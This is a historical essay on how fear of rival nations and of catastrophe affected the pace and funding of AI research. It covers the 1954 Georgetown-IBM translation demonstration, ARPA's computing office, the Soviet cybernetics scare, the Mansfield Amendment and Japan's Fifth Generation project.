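# How fear of rival nations and of catastrophe has influenced the pace of AI development since the 1950s

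## How fear can change the pace of research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people need intelligence for, such as translating a language, proving a theorem or writing software. Researchers have pursued it under that name since the mid-1950s, but at an uneven pace, with periods of generous funding alternating with periods when hardly anyone would pay for it. Much of this happened because computers became cheaper, companies saw profits, and scientists found the problem interesting. Fear also played a part in many of the changes of pace, from the American effort in 1954 to translate Russian by machine to the calls for a slowdown in 2026.

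### Three fears

A government that expects a hostile country to master a technology first will usually pay its own researchers to go faster. It may also try to hold the other country back by keeping results secret or refusing to sell it equipment, as the United States has done to China with advanced computer chips. Fear of a rival country can therefore speed up research in one country while slowing it in another.

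Companies fear each other in a similar way. In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and disclosed little about how it worked. Despite this secrecy, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think the release of o1 was enough of a hint because it showed competitors that the approach worked. R1 then put pressure on American companies, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

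Fear that AI will cause a catastrophe can lead people to try to slow its development or to speed it up. Many who have this fear have asked for safety tests or a pause. But someone who believes that a dangerous technology is coming anyway may conclude that careful people should build it first. The physicists who pressed for an American atomic bomb reasoned this way. Most of them acted out of fear that Nazi Germany alone would have such a weapon, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

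One decision can involve several of these fears at once. When Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he conceded that the systems might not reliably pursue their developers' goals. He went ahead because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### From a warning to a faster programme

The process usually starts with a report that a rival is ahead or that a danger is near. If the report persuades the people who control funding, they provide more money. The early years of the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, show this link with few other influences involved. Congress founded the agency in 1950 but gave it little money, partly because some members saw its education programmes as a federal takeover of local schools. In 1955 the foundation published *Soviet Professional Manpower*,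 a detailed study of Soviet progress in science and education. Congress then gave it $40 million and raised its education budget eightfold, according to *Tech-Politik*, a brief by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Frightened researchers may also stop publishing. Around 1940 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in the United States to keep their atomic results secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and in January 1941 the German physicist Walter Bothe wrongly ruled out graphite. The US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* explains that German scientists could not find the mistake in the open literature, so they had to depend on heavy water, which was expensive and hard to get. The secrecy slowed the German project, as Szilard had hoped. Secrecy can also harm the people who practice it, because errors last longer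 when outsiders cannot check the work.

In 2026 Hegseth gave his AI office a 30-day deadline to define measures of how quickly the armed forces were adopting AI, with reports due at least monthly after that. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that in the same speech he listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers he was "blowing up".

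*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, as a warning about military AI. Engineers developing the aircraft planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow effect but, under schedule pressure, carried out only 33. In April 2000 the same effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is evidence only that haste can lead to skipped tests.

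Fear of catastrophe can also add checks. President Biden ordered AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. President Trump rescinded the order as one of his first acts in office, and six months later the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race".

A warning can also have little effect. In April 1939 the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German War Office that a nuclear explosive would give the first country to use it "an unsurpassable advantage". His letter was as clear a statement of the danger of coming second as anything American officials read that year. The War Office supported some research, but no crash programme followed.

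### Arms races, race dynamics and the security dilemma

Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly than newspapers, which apply it to almost any rivalry over technology. Scharre uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of each other, not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. The standard example is the warship building of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Military AI did not come close to meeting this definition in 2020, when by one estimate the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

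Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster, or take more risk, because others might get ahead. They can arise without armies or any particular level of spending. Scharre gives the example of the stock market, where trading firms have automated their decisions down to the millisecond. This speed has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge within moments. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when prices move too quickly. Rival states have no regulator above them, so they would have to create any such rules themselves.

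A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the classic treatment, illustrates it with the same two navies. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, and its foreign secretary pointed out that no naval victory would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. To the Germans, that fleet could seize their colonies and strangle their trade whenever the two countries quarrelled. When Germany built a fleet of its own, Britain saw a weapon aimed at itself. (Jervis thinks the British were right about that, and that they overlooked how their own ships looked from the other side.)

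Jervis argues that the dilemma is sharpest when a state believes it could not survive falling behind. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought that if the Russians got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Much of the disagreement about racing to build AI is also about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Arbel and Tokson see only modest rewards in coming first, because knowledge of how to build AI leaks so quickly that no lead will last. But someone who expects AI systems to improve themselves, with each gain leading to the next, has reason to think even a small lead could become permanent. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can help create one, since each country sees the other's investment as proof of hostile intent.

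### Two precedents from the nuclear age

Officials who want AI to move faster like to invoke the atomic bomb. The US Energy Department said in a post, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". Belfield and Ruhl cite the Manhattan Project and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as a warning, calling both "mistaken sprints".

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, between 1942 and 1945. Researchers in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe, among them Szilard and Albert Einstein, warned the US government that Hitler might use it to build a bomb. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the height of the fear to mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that the Germans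 might be dropping bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. The United States then moved from research to production, at almost the same time as the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too long and cost too much. The American project spent about $2 billion and had employed some 485,000 people by August 1945. The German one spent an estimated 10 million marks, or about $4 million. These figures come from *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme. British intelligence had reached roughly that view by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who commanded the American project, did not trust it, and firm evidence came only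 in November 1944. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The United States went on to drop the bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

The missile gap was the belief, between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. It began with the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and grew after the launch of the satellite Sputnik that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it by boasting about mass production. In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 of these missiles on launchers by mid-1961. It had four, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. The United States had about forty at the time, according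 to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg. John F. Kennedy had meanwhile made the gap a theme of his campaign for president, and told the Senate that the country was "gambling with our survival", as Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported. Satellite photographs and information from a Soviet colonel who spied for the West led the agencies to cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961. By then the United States was already expanding its own weapons programmes. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, count about a dozen strategic programmes that it began or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957.

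### Four questions to ask of each case

These two stories make it tempting to assume that people always exaggerate a rival. They do not. Houghton, in a history of American scientific intelligence, describes the opposite error: the Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb almost four years before American experts expected it. Each case needs its own examination, and four questions cover most of what matters:

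1. What did people fear?
2. How accurate was the fear?
3. What changed in funding, secrecy and speed?
4. What would probably have happened without it?

What people fear can change while the work continues. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he spoke of that race in the past tense, as a reason for the money the government had already spent.

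A fear can be reasonable even when it is inaccurate. Groves held that without positive knowledge to the contrary he had to assume a full German effort, and that any other assumption would have been "unsound and dangerous" (quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation). He had some grounds for this, since Germany was the first country to use jet fighters, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Popp and colleagues calculate that it might have managed a few plutonium bombs had it begun an all-out programme by about mid-1940. Replying to Belfield's telling of this history, Ruhl suspected "some hindsight bias". He wrote that under that much uncertainty a government should weigh the possible outcomes, and one of them was a Nazi bomb. This argument seems right for 1942, but it is a weaker defence of the programme in 1944, which had not changed in response to new evidence.

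A more technical problem with the missile forecasts was that, until January 1960, the Pentagon reported how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and listeners mistook this for how many it would build. Greg Thielmann, a former diplomat, traces much of the confusion to this mistake in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. There is more room for error with AI, because satellites can photograph launch pads but can't count AI systems. Belfield and Ruhl also cite the engineer Missy Cummings's warning that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily.

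Changes in funding are the easiest to trace. In 1961 the new Kennedy administration considered adding about $2 billion to the following year's defence budget of $41.8 billion, more than half of it for buying equipment, according to papers published by the State Department. Changes in secrecy and speed leave fewer records. Secrecy can also slow research, as it did for the German physicists who never learned about graphite.

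It is hard to tell how much fear changed the pace of research because nobody can rerun history without it. Plans often exist before the alarm that gets them funded. CSIS found that virtually all of the new institutions usually credited to Sputnik had been on paper, or further along, before the launch. A programme can also continue after the reason for it has gone. The National Park Service notes that Kennedy, as president, supported the new Minuteman missile and the further development of long-range missiles, although there was no missile gap to close. One country's rush to build a weapon also changes what its rival is able to do. Belfield and Ruhl argue that without the Manhattan Project the Soviet Union would have had no American secrets to steal, and so would have built its own bomb later. That is plausible, but it depends on a guess about what either government would have spent on a bomb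 in peacetime. The best evidence is usually indirect, and comes from what officials had planned before the alarm and how much of the programme survived after the alarm had passed.

Warnings tend to come from people who gain when others believe them, often for innocent reasons. The people who know most about a foreign weapon are frequently those who build or operate the same kind at home. Thielmann points out that governments hire firms to assess threats, and that the same firms may later win contracts to counter them. Wellerstein judges that Compton's fear of a German bomb was genuine but also "self-serving", since it was a reason to expand Compton's own work. The National Science Foundation wrote the study of Soviet education that multiplied its own budget. In the recent American debate over whether to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, the head of a technology trade group called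 the ban "important in the race against China". The rival may benefit from these fears too, as Khrushchev suggested when he told his son that the number of Soviet missiles mattered less than that "Americans believed in our power".

People who benefit from a warning can still be right, though, and self-interest does not explain every mistake. In August 1960 the US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile build-up, forecast 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963. The Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money, which gave them good reason to doubt its numbers. Yet they also overestimated, forecasting 200 when the Soviet Union turned out to have 91 launchers.

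## The Soviet threat and the first AI funding, 1954 to 1973

Fear of Soviet bombers brought a lot of money into American computing before AI had a name. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force commissioned SAGE, a network of radars and computers for detecting an attack, which cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. IBM built 56 computers for it and earned more than $500 million. SAGE was out of date by the time the Air Force finished it in 1963, because missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, according to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999).

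Attempts to make computers do intellectual work cost far less. One of the first to win government money was a plan to translate Russian.

### Translating Russian by machine

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Roman letters into a computer, which printed them in English. The New York Times reported it on the front page. The demonstration was the idea of Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute. He had been General Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had worked for the forerunner of the CIA. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains that Dostert picked Russian for political reasons, since officials in Washington already worried about how little they knew of events in the Soviet Union.

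The system had a dictionary of 250 entries, which counted word stems and endings separately, and six rules. Each entry held one or two English equivalents and three codes. The first code determined which rule the program applied. Under most of the rules, the program then checked the second or third code of a neighbouring entry to decide which English word to print and, in some cases, whether to swap it with the word before. One of the sentences reporters liked best was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program handled it like this:

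| Russian entry | English choices | What the program did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Rule 6: copied the only choice | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Rule 2: found code 222 on the next entry, so took the second choice | angle |
| -a | of | Rule 3: found no code 23 on the entry before, so put "of" in front of it | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Rule 6: copied the only choice | is determined |
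| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Rule 5: found code 25 on the next word, so took the second choice | the relation |
| -yem | by | Rule 3: found no code 23, so put "by" in front | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of | Rules 6 and 3, as above | of length |
| dug- and -i | arc; of | Rules 6 and 3, as above | of arc |
| k | to / for | Rule 2: found code 221 on the next entry, so took the first choice | to |
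| radyius- | radius | Rule 6: copied the only choice | radius |
| -u | to / (nothing) | Rule 3: found code 23 on "k", so printed nothing | |

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." This was good English, and the program had correctly chosen "angle" over "coal". But the program had no grammatical categories such as noun or verb, and its makers had chosen sentences that would not need them. None of the sixty or so sentences was a question, a negative or a compound, and almost every verb was in the third person. Most came from organic chemistry, where the rules could have translated more sentences of the same pattern. The journalists preferred the twenty or so sentences on other subjects, but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for those.

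Dostert told reporters that machine translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, perhaps three. He estimated that about 100 rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Other researchers disliked the publicity, and none of them was close to ready to show results.

In early 1955 Defense Department officials told the CIA that they could not fund Dostert's project but would be very interested once someone had shown that it worked. Soviet researchers had meanwhile read about the New York demonstration, and by early 1956 they had a similar system ready to show on the first working Russian computer. That June Georgetown received a $100,000 grant from the National Science Foundation, which at the time looked like a response to the Soviet interest. Most of the money came from the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, was a good friend of Dostert's.

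So an American demonstration prompted Soviet research, which may then have helped to secure American funding. How much it helped is hard to say, because the CIA had wanted a translating machine since 1951. In a February 1956 letter, Dulles wrote that national security would benefit from having Soviet scientific literature in English as soon as possible after publication. Borel (1960) quoted this letter in *Machine Translation*, a statement to Congress on behalf of the CIA. Borel added that Americans were translating about 53 million words of Russian science a year, nearly all at government expense, and that the volume would soon outgrow the supply of competent translators. Borel also said that the Soviet translation programme "considerably exceeds our own in scope and size", although a shortage of computer time held it back.

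By 1964 the agencies paying for this research wanted independent advice, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee, known as ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee first considered whether the country was short of translations. *Language and Machines* (1966), its report, found no shortage and "no emergency in the field of translation." The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. The committee had not met any intelligence organisation that was asking for more money for human translation. Much of the Soviet literature was also less valuable than people had feared. In 1962 referees for American journals judged a sample of translated Soviet articles, and would have accepted 76 percent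 of those on cancer but only 31 percent in physiology and 23 percent in biophysics.

Machine translation had also performed poorly. After eight years, the Georgetown project still needed human editors, and its edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than human translations. Readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations and understood 29 percent less. When one system could not select a single meaning for a word, it gave several, as in "various/different cosmic aircraft". The committee noted that the 1954 sentences read better than the output of four newer systems. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison unfair because the 1954 program only had to translate sentences that its makers had prepared.

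ALPAC counted $19.8 million of government support for machine translation up to 1965: $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million directly from the CIA. Georgetown received about $1.7 million of this. Hutchins thinks American translation research received closer to $12 million to $13 million, since ALPAC's total includes computer equipment, work in Britain and a linguistics project that had little to do with translation. Even the higher figure is modest compared with the roughly $13 million the government was spending on translations every year.

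The report, which has a reputation for having killed the field, ended large-scale government funding for about two decades, but the decline had started earlier. Georgetown's funding stopped in 1963, and several other universities had closed their projects by 1964. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964, then fell again. Nelson (1967), who covered the report for Science, wrote that the sponsors had been growing more pessimistic for four or five years. The director of the Georgetown project told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four to five years, which was much the same promise Dostert had made thirteen years earlier.

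### From a summer grant to Project MAC

The research that gave AI its name began with private money. In 1955 the mathematicians John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their proposal started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The foundation's officers had doubts but gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses, while participants' companies paid for their own staff. These details come from the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999).

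The armed forces were already paying for some similar work. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program. In September 1957, a month before Sputnik, McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory there, gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some graduate students.

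People still call an event a "Sputnik moment" when it seems to prove that a rival has pulled ahead. The Defense Department responded to Sputnik itself by founding the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in 1958 to prevent more technological surprises. ARPA had nothing to do with AI at first. Its founders intended it as a military space agency, but within months it lost nearly all of that work to NASA, the new civilian agency, and turned to missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests.

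ARPA opened a computing office in 1962, partly because President Kennedy had called the year before for better command and control, the systems through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders. Another reason was that none of the armed services had much of a claim to computing, so ARPA could direct the work as it liked. Sputnik therefore led to AI funding only indirectly. It led to the creation of an agency that was free to fund risky research, and that agency took up computing four years later for other reasons, also related to the Cold War.

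The first head of the office was the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who argued in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would depend on it. At the time, people handed in a computing job, usually on punched cards, and waited for the result, a method known as batch processing. Licklider thought it "just ridiculous" to run a command system this way, as he recalled in an interview that the historian Slava Gerovitch quotes in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). He saw the problems of command as problems of communication between people and machines. He put research on programs that could understand language, recognise patterns and solve problems under the same heading.

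He seems to have believed this, but he also wanted much more than better command systems. In 1960, before he joined ARPA, he published a plan for a "symbiosis" of people and computers, and whenever he spoke to Pentagon officials he told them the mission was interactive computing. ARPA's director was busy with missile defence and let him pursue this.

The office had a budget of $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. Its best-known early programme was Project MAC, which began at MIT in 1963 and had received $25 million by 1970. Project MAC was mainly about time-sharing, in which one large computer switches between users so fast that each seems to have it to himself. About a third of its $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. This was roughly $770,000 a year at one university, about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. ARPA also supported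 AI on a large scale at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh and at Stanford. Newell, who worked at Carnegie Tech, later wrote that nothing like it "had been in our wildest imaginings".

AI might not have grown this fast without military money, because it is hard to see who else would have paid for research on ARPA's scale in the 1960s. IBM was the most likely private sponsor, but its interest had cooled. An internal report of about 1960 was strongly against broad support for AI, although some work on chess and checkers continued. The National Science Foundation spent most of its computing money on machines for university computing centres.

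Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, gives more of the credit for ARPA's funding to the researchers' own promises. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that this was "not scientific writing". Garvey believes the predictions persuaded ARPA to pay attention to AI and begin funding it. They may well have made the field look promising, but ARPA's computing office opened four years later under Licklider, who had his own plan. The timing of the funding fits Kennedy's request and Licklider's arrival better.

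### The cybernetics scare

In 1962, while ARPA was setting up its computing office, some officials in Washington came to believe that the Soviet Union was about to run its whole economy by computer. The idea came from cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central concept is feedback, as when a thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. Under Stalin, Soviet newspapers had called cybernetics a "pseudo-science". After his death, Soviet scientists took it up with enthusiasm, partly because it gave them a respectable name for fields that Stalin had suppressed, such as genetics.

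Some of them proposed to treat the economy as a single feedback system. Regional computer centres would collect data from factories, and a national network would link them so that planners could adjust production continuously. In October 1961 the Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the Communist Party's new programme gave cybernetics a leading part in building communism. An American reviewer of the book warned that Khrushchev's threat to "bury" the West might have referred partly to cybernetics.

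The CIA set up a special group to follow Soviet cybernetics. Its head, John Ford, described the danger to senior officials, including Attorney General Robert Kennedy, at the defense secretary's home on 15 October 1962. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to the president. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He warned that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it.

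On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning on to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that by 1970 "self-teaching computers" might control whole complexes of Soviet industries, and that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". In late November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner had earlier found a room for McCarthy and Minsky, and he regarded Wiener as his mentor.

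Wiesner's panel met several times in 1963, until Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended it. Its members included the economist Kenneth Arrow and John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC. In a letter of 1 November 1962, Arrow had written that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the research American corporations did to improve their own operations. He added that the Soviets had collected a mass of economic data that nobody knew how to use. Wiesner thought talk of a "cybernetics gap" was "ridiculous in the extreme".

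The Soviet Union actually had very little. In 1963 it founded an institute in Moscow to design the national system. In February 1964 CIA analysts reported that architects were drawing up plans for the system's headquarters, but the institute's staff were then sharing a few rooms and had no computer. The institute received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that it had to install in a local high school. Its first network connected two computers. All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find bottled champagne. The ministry of defence was building its own network and refused to share it. Many officials also opposed the plan because it threatened their power over economic decisions, and they delayed it until it came to nothing.

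Gerovitch thinks the CIA's analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists for government policy. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), a secret report since declassified, shows how this could happen. The analysts worked largely from Soviet publications. They had noticed more than 100 new computer centres in a year, and thought that some of these might join several thousand others in a national network. They admitted that the network was "still at an early stage", and accepted an American reviewer's judgement that the Soviet Union was behind overall in the theory of switching circuits. But they wrongly assumed that the government would build what its scientists had proposed. A similar mistake had contributed to the belief in a missile gap.

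Simon, who also took part in the panel's work, wrote in his memoirs, "Alas, our panel was too honest." He believed that if its members had told Wiesner the Soviet project was dangerous, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years. Instead they reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". The case is unusual because the people who rejected the warning worked in or near the fields that would have gained from it.

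Their honesty may not have hurt AI. ARPA's money began to reach Project MAC and other AI research in 1963, the year the panel met, and Minsky said of those years that "there was no way to spend that much money". Gerovitch suggests that the scare even helped, by drawing science administrators' attention to the way people and machines work together. Licklider knew Wiesner well, had worked closely with two members of the panel, and for a time divided his week between ARPA and Wiesner's office, so he almost certainly knew about the discussion.

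But the dates limit how much the scare can explain. ARPA had already decided to open a computing office, and Licklider took up his post in October 1962, the month of Ford's briefing and several weeks before the president asked for a panel. The plan he carried out there was two years old. At most, the scare could have made it easier for him to get larger budgets later. Gerovitch cites no budget request or decision that mentions Soviet cybernetics, and the growth from $9 million to $15 million by 1965 is not evidence either way. The scare also did some harm by associating cybernetics with communism, and federal agencies became reluctant to support research under that name. Heinz von Foerster, a leading figure in the field, remembered that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could".

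### The demand for military relevance

For most of the 1960s, AI researchers could treat ARPA's money as if it had no conditions. This began to change in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. Much of the AI money had previously been inside larger programmes such as Project MAC, so the change let officials and members of Congress see what the agency was spending on AI and ask what they were getting for it.

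In November of that year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". The main reason was the Vietnam War. Many Americans worried about the power of the military and its hold on university science, and some students protested against defence research on campus. The war was also squeezing the Pentagon's research budgets. The amendment did not last long, and some programme managers thought they would only have to describe the same projects in more military terms. But it left a lasting pressure to show results quickly. In the early 1970s more than half of the computing office's budget went to "exploratory development", a category closer to application than the basic research the office had once done exclusively.

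In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, surveyed the field for Britain's science research council. He was sceptical of most of it, especially robotics, and credited older disciplines for the successes of AI programs. The US Defense Department then appointed its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA, as the agency was called from 1972, moved money out of robotics and into work with a military purpose. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey. People close to these events disagree about how much Lighthill mattered. One historian credits his report with sharpening the focus of AI research, while Saul Amarel, a later head of DARPA's computing office, maintained that "it didn't affect this country".

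The sources also disagree about how much money the field lost. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, remembered contracts of $2 million a year "cut to almost nothing". He blamed the researchers, who had promised too much in their first proposals and, feeling that they could not promise less in the next one, promised more. Garvey calls this period the first AI winter, a time when funding and confidence fall because the field has not kept its promises. The National Research Council, however, found that DARPA's AI money for its three main universities did not "even diminish much", although the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results. Both accounts may be right, since an agency can ruin particular projects while its total spending hardly changes. But Moravec was recalling the most dramatic cases, and his memory of them is weak evidence that AI funding as a whole collapsed.

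In machine translation, funding fairly clearly fell because promises had failed, not because fear had faded. The Air Force cut its spending by more than half between 1959 and 1962, some of the most frightening years of the Cold War. The research's sponsors still feared the Soviet Union, but they had stopped believing that the machines would help. Another reason was that human translators were meeting the need. ALPAC wrote that it might have taken a different attitude to the research if there had been some pressing need for it, "but we find none". A stronger fear of missing Soviet discoveries might have kept a failing programme alive for longer.

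The failures of AI can't explain the Mansfield Amendment, which covered all military research and came four years before Lighthill's report. Americans still saw the Soviet Union as an enemy, but they were no longer as willing as they had been after Sputnik to let scientists spend defence money as they saw fit. Once officials began to ask for results, failed promises strongly influenced which AI projects suffered, including those in robotics and speech recognition.

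In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy committee. Its head, Pierce, who also chaired ALPAC, thought the task impossible, by Roberts's account. At the end of the five years, a program from Carnegie Mellon, as Carnegie Tech was now called, came close to meeting the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed in advance how to test it, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the effort had failed. The agency dropped its plan for another five years of work. It did not put large sums into speech recognition again until 1984, under its Strategic Computing program, when Japan was the rival that worried Washington.

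## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western response, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held an international conference in Tokyo to announce Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a ten-year plan to develop a new kind of computer with a budget of about $500 million. Unlike existing computers, which processed data, the new ones were meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Over the next few years the United States, Britain and the European Community started programmes that together cost several times as much.

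### What Japan planned

The project relied on logic programming, which Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had invented. In logic programming, people write down facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer searches for a way to combine them that answers a question. Given the facts that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each use of a rule is an inference. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American response, puts the speed of logic machines in 1983 at about 10,000 inferences a second. To go much faster, the Japanese researchers wanted to build parallel inference machines, in which many processors would work on different inferences at the same time.

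John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, visited ICOT, the institute that ran the project, and described it in Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had borrowed about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the leading Japanese computer companies for three years each. ICOT held open conferences and published a journal, both in English, and welcomed foreign scientists. McCarthy expected the parallel machines to work, because building them was straightforward engineering. He was less hopeful about making them intelligent, and when he asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, he was told "no-one".

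Garvey points out that the plans included no commercial products, although the participating companies hoped to have something to sell eventually. MITI also had a diplomatic reason to prefer long-term research. The American trade deficit with Japan was doubling about every two years, and Washington was complaining about Japanese industrial policy. MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), a review of a book by the financial analyst Scott Callon, explains that a futuristic project tended not to worsen these tensions because it posed no immediate threat to American trade. The Fifth Generation project did worsen them, however.

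### Feigenbaum's warning

Few Americans knew the project better than Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University. MITI's planners had consulted him and loosely based the project on his expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and MYCIN helped doctors diagnose blood infections. The MYCIN team kept the medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them, so other people could replace the medical rules with rules about a different subject. The National Research Council describes how companies later sold reusable programs of this kind, called "shells."

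In an invited speech at the Tokyo conference, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. By Garvey's account, Feigenbaum returned to the United States and immediately began visiting computer science departments, at his own expense, to warn them about the project. He also testified to Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and suggested DARPA, which had long funded his work, as one of the institutions that could respond.

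In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was becoming more important than raw materials to the wealth of nations, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had no choice but to try to dominate the computer industry and the new business of selling knowledge. If Japan succeeded, they wrote, it would become the world's leading industrial power, and the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large national project in response and called it "essential to the national defense".

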